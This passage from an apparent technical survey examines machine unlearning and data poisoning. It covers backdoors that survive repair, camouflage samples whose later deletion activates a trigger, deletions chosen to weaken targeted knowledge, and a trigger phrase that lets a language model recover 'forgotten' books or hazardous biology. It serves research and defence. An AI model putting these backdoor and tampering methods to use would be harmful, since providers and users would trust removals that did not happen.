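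The methods did better against an attack designed to lower ResNet-18's accuracy on everything. These are the test accuracies after ten epochs (passes over the data) of unlearning:

| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
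| Fine-tuning only the last layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |

A model retrained without the poison reached 89.2% accuracy. Fine-tuning came closest, recovering about 87% of the lost accuracy when 1,250 images were poisoned. Training on the retain set helped here because that set was clean. SCRUB came second by Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, recovering about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, although they write that it completely failed against this attack.

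Changing only the last layers was worse than doing nothing, probably because the earlier layers still processed images in the way they had learned from the poison. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues placed no limit on how much this attack could alter each image, and they acknowledge that such an attack may be unrealistic.

For their fourth attack, they added faint random noise to training images. The noise has no noticeable effect on the model's accuracy, but it makes a sensitive test for traces. Let ξ be the noise added to one image and ε its standard deviation. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean version of that image, which gives the change to the image that would raise the loss fastest. The test computes

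I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖g‖),

which measures how closely the gradient lines up with the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, the values of I for many images have an average near zero and a standard deviation of 1. Training on the noisy images shifts the average.

One example with 750 noisy images used noisy gradient descent, which fine-tunes on the retain set while adding random noise to every step. The average was −0.35 before unlearning and −0.23 afterwards, compared with 0.01 for fresh noise that the model had never seen, so the update removed about a third of the trace.

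Noisy gradient descent came closest to removing the traces from ResNet-18 in the main comparison. Pawelczyk and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm for 1% of fresh noise, so perfect removal would give a detection rate of 1%. The test detected 2.8% of the training noise before unlearning and 1.5% after noisy gradient descent. Ordinary fine-tuning left the rate at 2.8%. Accuracy after noisy gradient descent was 87.3%, compared with 89.9% for retraining. The method was not as successful on text, where it lowered GPT-2's accuracy by roughly 10%.

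Most of these methods did well against a standard membership inference attack, so a provider that relied on it would conclude that the data was gone. But the noise was harmless and the remaining traces were small, so the test with noise shows that removal was incomplete but doesn't show that any harm could return.

Results for other attacks are more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the provider has found all the poison, and reports that how well unlearning worked on ResNet-18 varied considerably with the type of attack and its setting. The PGU method failed to maintain accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Fine-tuning with a penalty that drives weights to zero gave the best balance between accuracy and removal.

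SSD's success also depends on the attack. It partly removed Goel and colleagues' white-pixel trigger even when some of the poison was missing from the forget set, but it failed to remove Pawelczyk and colleagues' noise even with a complete forget set. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. It is therefore too broad to conclude that unlearning fails to remove poison, although the "Disney" result shows that it can fail on an ordinary backdoor even with a complete forget set.

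### Why updates miss part of the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisoned samples move a model's weights further than ordinary samples do, so an update with limited compute cannot move them all the way back. They trained a simple classifier on ResNet-18's features and found that removing 384 poisoned images changed the weights much more than removing 384 random ones. In a separate linear regression, they had to remove 3,200 ordinary samples to match the effect of removing 1,000 poisoned ones.

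The other explanation is that training on clean images does not move the weights in the direction that would undo the poison. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, its output on clean images depends only on a, and poison has moved b from 0 to 3. Training on clean images adjusts a, but the gradient for b is zero, so b stays at 3 however long the provider trains. Only an update that uses the poisoned samples can move it back.

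In the linear regression, the gradients from clean data were almost perpendicular to the change needed to undo the poison. The design of the test favours this result, because each clean sample had 1,000 input values but only 50 of them varied appreciably, which left many directions that clean training could hardly affect. In ResNet-18, the gradients must not have been fully perpendicular to that change, because fine-tuning on clean images restored most of the lost accuracy.

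If clean updates leave b unchanged, unrelated deletion requests would preserve a backdoor without strengthening it. The backdoor would return only if an update changed b, or changed the rest of the network so that b had an effect again.

### A low attack success rate with the backdoor still in place

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports a similar separation in much larger models. The paper uses singular value decomposition to split the weight changes from fine-tuning on poisoned data and on clean data into their main directions, then compares the two sets. Most directions in the poisoned update were within 30° of the clean update, but in each of six attacks at least one was more than 70° away. Removing such directions brought ASR to zero.

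The paper's method, OrthoPurify, needs the original pretrained weights and a few clean samples. It fine-tunes the pretrained model for eight steps on 64 samples to estimate what a clean update looks like, then finds the directions in the suspect update that differ from it by more than 50°. If ΔW is the suspect model's change from the pretrained weights and the columns of D are these directions, the repaired weights are

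W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW · D · Dᵀ.

This subtracts only the part of the change along the suspicious directions. Removing the same number of directions at random gave erratic results. For the BadNets trigger on the LLaVA model, ASR averaged 71% after random removal, compared with 0% after OrthoPurify.

The results for the other defences are evidence that a backdoor can survive a repair that looks successful. The paper measures how much of the squared size of the weight change along the suspicious directions remains after each defence. OrthoPurify left at most 17%. Fine-tuning on clean data and three pruning methods all left at least 93%, and some increased it. One of these, Fine-Pruning, had cut the ASR of BadNets on LLaVA from 99.4% to 0.6% in an image-captioning test, so by the usual measure the backdoor appeared to be gone.

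A further test suggests how this is possible. When the weight change contained only the suspicious directions, ASR was also low, so the backdoor needs the surrounding weights to work. Fine-Pruning may have broken the connection between the directions and those weights while leaving the directions in place, in which case later training could restore the connection. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* warns of the same danger.

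In the paper's re-injection test, ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify than after Fine-Pruning or CLP, another pruning method. The comparison with CLP means little, because CLP had left ASR at 50% to 60% before new poison was added. Fine-Pruning had reduced ASR to below 4% for both attacks, so the rapid return of ASR after 50 samples is more informative, although the test had no never-poisoned model for comparison.

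The question for deletion requests is whether ordinary updates, without fresh poison, can have a similar effect.

### What further updates might do

The same paper's results for clean fine-tuning give a partial answer. They cover 24 combinations of model, task and attack, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean samples with no prior attempt to hide or remove the backdoor. ASR fell in all but one of them, though it stayed above 80% in 14. The exception was the BadNets trigger on LLaVA in a question-answering test, where ASR rose from 92.3% to 99.2%. Clean training can therefore strengthen a working backdoor, but in these tests it usually weakened the backdoor or left it nearly unchanged. Some of the largest drops came with severe damage to the model. In one case, ASR fell from 97% to 0.2% while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 84% to 9%.

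Suppressed information can return when a model is trained further. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers unlearn individual training examples, which reduced accuracy on those examples to about 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten examples, and accuracy on those examples returned to nearly 100%.

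A provider does something similar when it fulfils one person's deletion request and then fine-tunes the model to fulfil another's. But the forgotten examples were ordinary images, which clean retained images are probably more likely to revive than a trigger.

None of these studies repaired a backdoored model and then processed a series of unrelated deletion requests, so the claim that each further round gives a surviving backdoor another chance to return is an inference. The inference is well supported when undiscovered poison remains in the retain set and the updates train on it. It is weaker when only traces in the model's weights remain, because a trace could stay dormant through any number of rounds if clean training seldom affects those weights.

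Even a small risk per round would matter to a provider handling many requests. If each update had a 2% chance of reviving the backdoor, independently of the others, the chance of at least one revival in 50 rounds would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The 2% is illustrative, and the risk would fall over time if updates also eroded the trace.

Leftover images and leftover weights may be most dangerous together. Suppose the provider finds 450 of the 500 yellow-square images, and an update brings ASR close to zero but leaves the backdoor's main direction in the weights. The remaining 50 images might be too few to teach the trigger to a new network but enough to revive it in this one, just as 50 samples were enough to revive a backdoor after Fine-Pruning. Those samples were used without clean images, whereas the provider's 50 would be scattered among 9,500 clean photographs. The clean photographs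 would slow relearning in any single update, but the poisoned images would still be there for the next one.

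## The view that deletion requests are a route of attack

In most cases so far, the people requesting deletions only wanted their own data removed, and any harm was a side effect. Security researchers study requests made by attackers. An unlearning update depends on its forget set, so anyone who can choose the forget set has some influence over the new weights.

An attacker may plant a backdoor along with data that hides it, then request the deletion of the data that hides it. Alternatively, the attacker may contribute only ordinary data and later choose which parts to withdraw. Language models can be attacked in another way, because many unlearning methods train on the text to be forgotten, and the attacker may have written that text.

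### A toy model of camouflage

A camouflage sample carries the trigger but keeps its correct label. For the traffic-sign network, it would be a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square, labelled "stop". The attacker's poisoned photographs look much the same but are labelled "speed limit". While both kinds are in the training data, they train the network towards conflicting labels for stop signs with the square.

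Suppose the network chooses between these two labels by adding up evidence for "speed limit". A stop sign contributes −4, and a yellow square contributes w, a weight that the network learns. For a stop sign with a yellow square, the probability of the answer "speed limit" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − w)).

During training, each poisoned sample raises w by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each camouflage sample lowers it by an amount proportional to p. With P poisoned samples and C camouflage samples, w settles where P(1 − p) = C·p, which gives

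p = P / (P + C) and w = 4 + ln(P / C).

Say the attacker contributes 100 poisoned samples and 500 camouflage samples, then requests deletion of the camouflage in batches. If the provider retrains the network after each batch, the results are as follows:

| Camouflage samples left | Weight on the trigger (w) | Probability of "speed limit" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.39 | 17% | Stop |
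| 300 | 2.90 | 25% | Stop |
| 200 | 3.31 | 33% | Stop |
| 101 | 3.99 | 49.8% | Stop |
| 99 | 4.01 | 50.3% | Speed limit |
| 50 | 4.69 | 67% | Speed limit |
| 10 | 6.30 | 91% | Speed limit |

The first 399 deletions raise w but don't change the prediction. The prediction flips once fewer camouflage samples than poisoned ones remain. With no camouflage left, w keeps rising as long as training continues. Nobody has added poison since the start, and each retrained network is exactly what the remaining data should produce.

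In a real network, the predictions for different photographs would flip at different points, so the attack success rate (ASR) would rise more gradually. An approximate update might also flip a prediction sooner than retraining would. Gradient ascent on camouflage samples trains the network not to predict "stop" for images with a yellow square, so it raises w directly, whereas retraining only removes the samples that kept w low.

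### Camouflage in image classifiers

Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *ReVeil*, tested this mechanism with four kinds of trigger on four image datasets. They made camouflage by slightly altering triggered images and labelling them correctly, with five camouflage samples for every poisoned one. They then removed all the camouflage using a simple version of SISA, an exact method. These are the average attack success rates over the four triggers:

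| Dataset | Poison without camouflage | Poison with camouflage | After deletion of the camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 17.9% | 99.3% |
| German traffic signs | 97.6% | 6.6% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.7% | 9.2% | 93.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.0% | 11.6% | 95.2% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than two points on average, and three standard detection methods stopped flagging the networks once there was enough camouflage.

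On CIFAR-10, the results are close to the toy model's probabilities. With equal numbers of poisoned and camouflage samples, ASR was 52% to 63%, compared with 50% in the toy model. With five times as much camouflage, it was 17% to 19%, compared with 17%. The match may be partly coincidence, since ASR counts final predictions, not probabilities, and the other datasets gave lower figures.

ReVeil requires no access to the provider's model, whereas the earlier *Hidden Poison* attack needed full access and UBA-Inf needed extra data to train a substitute model. But ReVeil needs many samples. The poison was between 1% and 10% of the clean data, depending on the trigger, and the camouflage was five times that, or between 5% and 50%. At the upper end, the attacker would have to supply one camouflage image for every two clean images, then ask the provider to delete all the camouflage images.

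### Choosing clean data to delete

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024), showed that an attacker may not need to poison anything. Their simplest example of unlearning is a single step of gradient ascent:

new weights = old weights + μ · (sum of the loss gradients for the deleted samples),

where μ sets the strength of the update. Each deleted sample adds its own push to the weights, so choosing the samples means choosing the overall direction.

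Suppose the attacker owns six ordinary photographs in the training data. Deleting each one separately would change the network's score for "speed limit" on images with a certain pattern by +0.5, +0.4, +0.3, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5 respectively. Deleting all six has no net effect, and deleting a random selection tends to have little effect. Deleting only the first three raises the score by 1.2. The attacker can also choose the pattern to suit the deletions, because no trigger has to be in the training data beforehand.

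In the other version of the attack, the attacker poisons a few images of the target class in advance without changing their labels. This creates a weak backdoor, which the attacker then strengthens by deleting selected samples. Liu and colleagues tested the version without poison on CIFAR-10 and 100 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the version with poison on CIFAR-10. The attacker had contributed 10% to 50% of the training data. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 network and the one-step update:

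| Dataset and poison | Attacker's share of the data | Data deleted | ASR, chosen deletions | ASR, random deletions | Clean accuracy, chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 10% | 2.1% | 72.3% | 1.8% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 50% | 4.1% | 92.3% | 1.7% | 78.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, none | 10% | 2.8% | 54.5% | 0.3% | 60.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, none | 50% | 7.7% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 52.5% |
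| CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | 10% | 1.6% | 58.4% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | 50% | 3.9% | 86.3% | 26.7% | 79.4% |

The gap between chosen and random deletions looks largest without poison, but the triggers in that comparison also differed. The random baseline used a random trigger and the attack used an optimised one, which might fool a network even if nobody had deleted anything. A fairer comparison would have tested the optimised trigger on the network before the deletions. The deletions probably contribute, because the attack success rate rose when Liu and colleagues made the update stronger.

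The results with poisoned data are better evidence, since the attacker fixed the trigger in advance. The attack success rate was 37.4% before any deletions. When the attacker held half the data, chosen deletions raised it to 86.3%, while random ones lowered it to 26.7%.

The attack noticeably reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 91% before the deletions. Accuracy fell by about 12 points when the attacker had half the data and by four or five points when the attacker had 10%. A provider might attribute the smaller drop to the normal effects of unlearning.

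Without poison, the attack success rate (ASR) was still about 75% when 60% of the deleted samples came from other users, and between 68% and 78% when the attacker guessed the wrong unlearning method. Not knowing the model mattered more. When the attacker could only query the network and had to plan the deletions on a substitute, ASR ranged from 22% to 65% without poison and from 49% to 77% with it.

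Deleting clean data can also damage a model without creating a backdoor. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024), the attacker contributes unusually informative data and then withdraws it. Deleting about 1% of the dataset in this way caused a 50% loss of accuracy, at least five times the loss from normal unlearning.

Language models are vulnerable to a more selective form of this attack. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models unlearn certain entities, such as people or brands, to damage their knowledge of others that no request had named. This is possible because a model may store unrelated entities in overlapping patterns of activity, so an update that weakens one also weakens the other.

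They scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 before and after unlearning, using Llama and Qwen models and three subject areas. On average, the score for the unnamed targets fell by 0.33 when the requests named entities with high overlap, and by 0.05 when the same number of requests named random ones. Scores for unrelated entities fell by 0.08 and 0.03 respectively, so the requests mostly harmed answers about the targets. In the worst case, Llama's score on demographic groups dropped from 0.85 to 0.28.

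The harm here is lost knowledge and involves no trigger. It could also happen by accident if ordinary users requested deletion of the wrong combination of entities. Li and colleagues matched the two sets of requests by number but not by how thoroughly the models forgot the requested entities, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

### Attacks that are harder to spot

Camouflage has two weaknesses for the attacker. The samples being deleted contain the trigger, so a provider who inspects the request might notice it. Poisoned samples also usually have wrong labels, which the provider might find by checking the training data. Later attacks remove one or both weaknesses.

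*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) presents the Clean Unlearning Attack, in which the deleted images are ordinary and unaltered. "Clean" describes only the forget set, since the attacker poisons about 5% of the training data, though all the labels stay correct. For the traffic-sign network, the attacker would put a faint trigger on some speed-limit signs and some stop signs, making the trigger weak evidence for either label. When the attacker then has clean photographs of stop signs deleted, the network loses much of its ability to recognise stop signs but keeps the link between the trigger and "speed limit".

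Arazzi and colleagues tested five approximate unlearning methods on four image datasets. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 26% and 28% before unlearning. Fisher Forgetting, which changes the weights that carry information about the deleted images, raised ASR to at least 88% on every dataset. Gradient ascent on handwritten digits caused the smallest increase, from 28% to 48%. I-BAU helped the most of the three backdoor defences they tried, but ASR still reached 57% to 71%.

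The attack is easier to detect than one would expect from a clean forget set. Fisher Forgetting lowered accuracy on the deleted images to 0%. If the network also failed on other images of the same class, a routine test would show it. The networks were also weak to begin with, with accuracy on the retained images of 71% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

Arazzi and colleagues report a large improvement over the poisoned version of Liu and colleagues' attack, in which the attack success rate rose from 23% to 45%. But those two figures come from a network with 0.5% of its training data poisoned, a tenth as much as in the Clean Unlearning Attack.

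Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, object that this attack assumes a provider that accepts deletion requests too readily. The attacker asks the provider to delete clean versions of the poisoned images, which the attacker may never have submitted. A careful provider would delete only data that the requester contributed and that the model trained on. Their own attack meets this condition and keeps every label correct.

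In this camouflage attack, the attacker simulates the provider's training and unlearning to train two image generators, one for images that teach the backdoor and one for camouflage images that suppress it. The backdoor images made up 1% of the training data and the camouflage images 3%. On CIFAR-10, deleting 250 camouflage images raised the attack success rate from 9% to 89% with SISA and from 13% to 88% with a gradient-ascent method. Clean accuracy barely changed with SISA but fell by ten points with gradient ascent. Zhao and colleagues saw similar losses in accuracy after deleting the same number of clean images, so the unlearning method was probably responsible.

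The effect is surprisingly large for so few deletions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the attacker planted about 500 backdoor images and 1,500 camouflage images, then had 250 of the camouflage images deleted, leaving 1,250. In the toy model, that would raise the probability of the attacker's label only from 25% to 29%. Zhao and colleagues also found that a network trained with just 1,000 camouflage images had an ASR of 22%. Gradient ascent might explain the gap, because it pushes the network away from the correct label on triggered images. But SISA only retrains, so the 250 deleted images would have to have suppressed the backdoor far more than the remaining 1,250 did.

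### Camouflage without labels

*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends camouflage to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from recordings of earlier observations, actions and rewards. These recordings have no labels to alter, so the attacker contributes two sets with the same trigger and equally high rewards, one showing bad actions and the other showing good ones. While both sets are present, the good actions compete with the bad ones. Deleting the recordings of good actions leaves the system with only the bad ones to follow when the trigger appears.

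They used two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, and three learning algorithms. A robot's return is the total reward it collects in one attempt. The attacker showed the trigger for at most ten time steps, and the provider handled the deletion by retraining from scratch. The table shows how much the trigger lowered the return:

| Robot and algorithm | Before deletion | After deleting clean recordings | After deleting camouflage |
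|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 173 | 244 | 934 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 663 | 405 | 1,626 |
| Hopper, IQL | 936 | 787 | 1,110 |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 131 | 219 | 786 |
| Walker2d, BCQ | −106 | −303 | 877 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 218 | −154 | 464 |

The middle column is a control and shows that deleting an equal number of clean recordings did not have the same effect. The strength of the attack varied. For Hopper with TD3+BC, the trigger lowered the return by 5% before the deletion and 26% afterwards. With IQL, it already lowered the return by 26% before the deletion, so the camouflage had not hidden the backdoor well.

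The result for Walker2d with BCQ is partly due to the measure used. The robot's return with the trigger hardly changed, falling from 1,822 to 1,777. Its return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654, which accounts for most of the increase in the gap between the two.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the provider's algorithm, but in the experiments the attacker generated the bad actions with the same kind of algorithm as the provider's. The amount of poison also varied from one combination to the next. The attack works only if the provider deletes one batch of a contributor's recordings and keeps the other. If the provider deleted everything from that contributor, that would remove the poison too, though an attacker with two accounts might get around this.

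Similar attacks exist for federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send the provider only model updates. Li and colleagues describe one that uses camouflage samples to suppress a backdoor during training, then reactivates it through unlearning requests.

### Requests that carry the attack

The attacks described so far depend on which data the provider deletes. If the provider does not check the text of a request against the original training data, the attacker can also alter that text to change what the model learns from the deletion. Gradient ascent and similar methods calculate their updates from the submitted text, so an altered request is a form of training data.

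Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, compared altered deletion requests with unaltered ones. They attacked models that write out their reasoning before answering, and had the models classify film reviews as positive or negative. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was wrong and another model judged the reasoning to be consistent with that answer. Choosing which unaltered reviews to delete worked better than deleting random ones, and adding a short, optimised string of text to each deleted review worked better still. When the attacker deleted 5% of the data, optimised strings succeeded three times as often as random strings.

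In one example, the model classified a negative review as positive, and its explanation was based on the word "superior", which a reader would find plausible. The test covered only 20 target reviews, and in its main version the attacker knew the model and its training data.

In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made forgetting conditional by adding a trigger phrase to a tenth of the examples to be forgotten. After the update, the model forgot the material in ordinary prompts but still gave the original answers when the phrase was present. A provider who tested the model without the phrase would conclude that the deletion had worked.

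| Material and method | Original model | Ordinary unlearning | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, NPO | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Books, RMU | 99.7 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 67.3 |
| News, NPO | 56.3 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 40.7 |
| Dangerous biology, RMU | 67.1 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 58.1 |
| Dangerous biology, NPO | 67.1 | 22.8 | 29.1 | 38.7 |

The scores for books and news measure how closely the model reproduces deleted passages word for word. The biology scores are percentages of correct answers on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. After ordinary unlearning, adding the phrase made little difference, so the recovery came from the tampering. With NPO, recovery was nearly complete for books but weak for biology.

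This attacker has much more power than someone submitting a deletion request. Shang and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the unlearning process, including the training objective. The threat is more realistic when one organisation carries out the unlearning and another downloads the model, since the second organisation has only the first one's claim that the dangerous knowledge is gone.

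Shang and colleagues also name "re-poisoning during iterative updates" as a weakness of using unlearning as a defence, and cite the Clean Unlearning Attack among their sources. That attack plants its poison before training and activates it in a single unlearning phase, so it doesn't test repeated updates.

The "benign token" attack needs less control. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes it as linking common, harmless words to unlearning behaviour, which makes the model broadly less useful. If an attacker filled a request with the word "please", for example, the model might learn to treat "please" as a sign of forgotten material and give poor answers to anyone who used it. Something similar can happen without an attacker, when ordinary users ask questions that happen to contain words from the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) considers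 this case and argues that such words should have minimal effect on the model's other answers.

As the experiments on unlearning refusals showed, deletion requests can also weaken a model's safety training.

### What each attack requires

All of these attacks require the provider to carry deletions through to the model's weights. The other requirements differ considerably:

| Attack | What the attacker needs in the training data | What the provider must process | What the attacker must know |
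|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeil (Alam and colleagues) | Poison and five times as much camouflage | Deletion of the camouflage alone | Nothing about the model or the unlearning method |
| Chosen deletions (Liu and colleagues) | 10–50% of the data, with or without a little poison | Deletion of selected samples | The model, or a way to query it; knowing the method helps |
| Clean Unlearning Attack (Arazzi and colleagues) | About 5% poisoned, with correct labels | Deletion of clean images from another class | The task and some of the data, but not the model's design |
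| Clean-label camouflage (Zhao and colleagues) | 1% backdoor images and 3% camouflage, with correct labels | Deletion of some of the attacker's own camouflage | Enough to simulate training and unlearning |
| Reinforcement learning (Wang and colleagues) | Usually up to 10% of the recordings | Deletion of one batch while keeping another | Officially nothing, but the tests used a matching type of algorithm |
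| Unnamed entities (Li and colleagues) | Nothing | Requests about selected entities | The model's internals, or those of a related model |
| Altered reviews (Chen and colleagues) | Nothing extra | Requests with added text | The model and its data, or a substitute for both |
| Tampered forget set (Shang and colleagues) | Nothing extra | An unlearning process that the attacker controls | Everything |

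Several of the attacks on classifiers need a large share of the training data. One person could plausibly supply 10% of a small dataset that a company collects from volunteers, but not 10% of the text used to train a large language model. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so an attacker might be able to supply enough of one. The attacks on language models avoid this problem, but they depend on providers accepting requests about whole entities or using text that the requester supplies.

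## Does retraining from scratch prevent the problem?

Many of the failures so far involve an approximate update that left something in the weights or disturbed an earlier deletion. Full retraining after each request avoids such updates, but re-poisoning is not only a defect of approximate methods. Retraining reliably prevents only forgetting reversal, and in two situations it can bring harmful behaviour back.

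### Retraining and the four meanings

Forgetting reversal cannot happen under full retraining, because the new model starts from fresh weights and keeps nothing from the old one that a later round could restore. The order of earlier deletions also has no effect, though it can affect the result of approximate updates. Accuracy on deleted examples may still vary between retrained models, but only because of chance and changes in the retain set.

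Tests by Schoepf and colleagues showed that retraining from scratch does not prevent the problem if any poisoned data remains in the retain set, because the new network learns the trigger from that data.

Retraining can also undo a repair that worked. If the provider used Potion to remove the yellow-square backdoor but never found the attacker's other 400 images, retraining for an unrelated request discards the repair along with the old weights, and the new network learns the backdoor from those images. A light approximate update, though less rigorous, would be less dangerous here because it might leave the repair in place.

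A retrained model is as vulnerable to re-injection as any other, though it should have no remnants of the old backdoor to speed up relearning.

Retraining from scratch activates a camouflaged backdoor. This happens in the toy model, with full retraining after each batch of deletions, and in the real experiments.

### Hidden Poison

In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) had the provider retrain from scratch because other unlearning methods try to imitate the result of doing so. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one image that is not in the training data. They give the example of a social media platform that filters images automatically. An attacker who wants the filter to pass a damaging picture of a politician could plant the attack early and activate it just before an election.

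The attacker knows the network's design and can calculate gradients on a trained copy, for example because they have the training data. They contribute a poison set and a camouflage set, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255 and keeping every label correct. After the provider trains on all the data, the attacker asks for the camouflage set to be deleted, and the provider retrains on the rest.

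In one trial the target was a photograph of a deer, which the attacker wanted the network to call a bird. The poison consisted of bird photographs, altered so that training on them would move the weights in the same direction as training on the deer with the label "bird". The camouflage consisted of deer photographs that pushed the other way. To make them, Di and colleagues minimised

ψ = 1 − cos(g_target, g_camouflage),

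where g_target is the gradient of the loss on the target image with its true label, and g_camouflage is the summed gradient of the camouflage images. When ψ is near zero, a training step on the camouflage also teaches the network the right answer for the target.

A simpler version shows why the two sets can cancel. It has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a loss of −y·f(x), where y is the label and f(x) is the model's output. A poisoned image adds −y·f(x) to the total loss and a copy with the opposite label adds +y·f(x), so the model trains as if neither were there. Once the copy is deleted, retraining gives the poisoned image its full effect. The cancellation is exact only for this loss, and a provider could spot such pairs by looking for identical images with opposite labels.

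Di and colleagues tested six networks on CIFAR-10, with poison and camouflage sets each equal to 0.6% of the clean data, or about 300 images. The attack counted as a complete success if the network classified the target correctly before the deletion and gave it the attacker's label after retraining.

| Network | Attacker's label after retraining | Also correct before deletion |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 trials | 4 of 5 trials |
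| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The poison usually worked, but hiding it was harder. For ResNet-34, this report uses the paper's detailed results, which show a lower rate of successful hiding than its main text. Average accuracy on other images stayed within about four points of the clean network's. A linear classifier that separated animals from machines was easier to attack, and the attack succeeded completely in 7 of 10 trials.

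On Imagenette and the similar dataset Imagewoof, the complete attack worked in roughly 20% to 40% of trials. It needed more than 6% poison and more than 6% camouflage, and accuracy changed by up to seven points. These figures are approximate because some of the reported percentages are impossible with the stated five trials.

In a separate test on ResNet-18 with 1% poison, camouflage hid 80% of successful poisonings when the poison and camouflage sets were the same size, but only 40% when the camouflage set was half as large. Randomly flipping and rotating the training images, a common way to improve accuracy, made the poison less effective but the camouflage more effective. It raised the complete attack's success rate from 20% of trials to 60%.

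Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a threat, because an attacker can rehearse the attack privately and use only a version that works. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This assumes that a version that works in rehearsal also works in the provider's own training run. Other researchers have since found defences against this method of making poison, but the same attack could use a different method.

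These trials are few and involve one deletion and no trigger. With ten target images at once, the poison worked only 21% of the time, so the results don't apply directly to a backdoor that must work on any image with a yellow square. ReVeil and the clean-label attack by Zhao and colleagues are better evidence for triggers, and both worked under SISA. Zhao and colleagues also designed their trigger not to fool a clean network. In all these attacks, the provider does exactly what the definition of unlearning requires.

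### Requests that depend on earlier models

SISA's guarantee can fail when people choose deletions based on earlier models. SISA keeps its original random shards, and a published model can reveal something about them, whereas full retraining draws new random numbers every time.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, by Gupta, Jung and colleagues, gives a simple example. Suppose the training data holds 900 photographs, each stored twice, and the provider scatters the 1,800 copies at random over three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that recognises only its own photographs, and the three models vote. The vote is right when a photograph's two copies are in different shards, which happens for about 600 of the 900. Someone queries the system to find those 600 and has them deleted. Both copies of each remaining photograph are in the same shard, so the vote is wrong on all 300. Full retraining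 would shuffle the remaining copies again and get about 200 right.

They then tested real networks on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, using two or six shards and making every shard's model public. Networks tend to assign overly high probabilities to the correct labels of images they have trained on, so the attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model gave its correct label the highest probability. The attacker deleted every image that seemed to belong to the first half of the shards, then checked whether those shards' models had become less accurate than the others. After full retraining, this would happen 50% of the time. With SISA, the rate differed enough from 50% to show that the guarantee had failed.

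Their remedy uses differential privacy, which adds noise so that an output reveals little about any single input. Here the inputs are the random choices made in training, such as which example went to which shard, rather than the usual personal records. If published predictions reveal almost nothing about those choices, later deletion requests are almost independent of them, and the original proof nearly applies. Suppose a method guarantees that, for requests fixed in advance, the probability of any outcome is at most e^α times its probability under retraining, plus a small allowance. For requests that depend on earlier predictions, the factor becomes e^(α + ε′), where ε′ is small if the published predictions are private enough.

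The provider can get this privacy by adding noise to the shards' vote, but every answer uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the provider must retrain with new shards. If ε and δ set the total privacy budget and ε₁ is the cost of one answer, the number of answers between retrainings is at most

ε² / (8 · ε₁² · ln(1/δ)).

With ε = 0.5, ε₁ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that allows 22 answers, far too few for a public service. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their constants would rarely be useful in practice. In their experiments, much less noise than the theorem requires was enough to stop this particular attack, with a modest loss of accuracy.

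*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a stronger requester, who sees the training data and every updated model and picks one example to delete per round, up to a fixed limit. Full retraining with fresh random numbers would block the attack on shards, but it would not stop this requester from using what they see to choose which data the next model is trained on.

### Certified removal and its error budget

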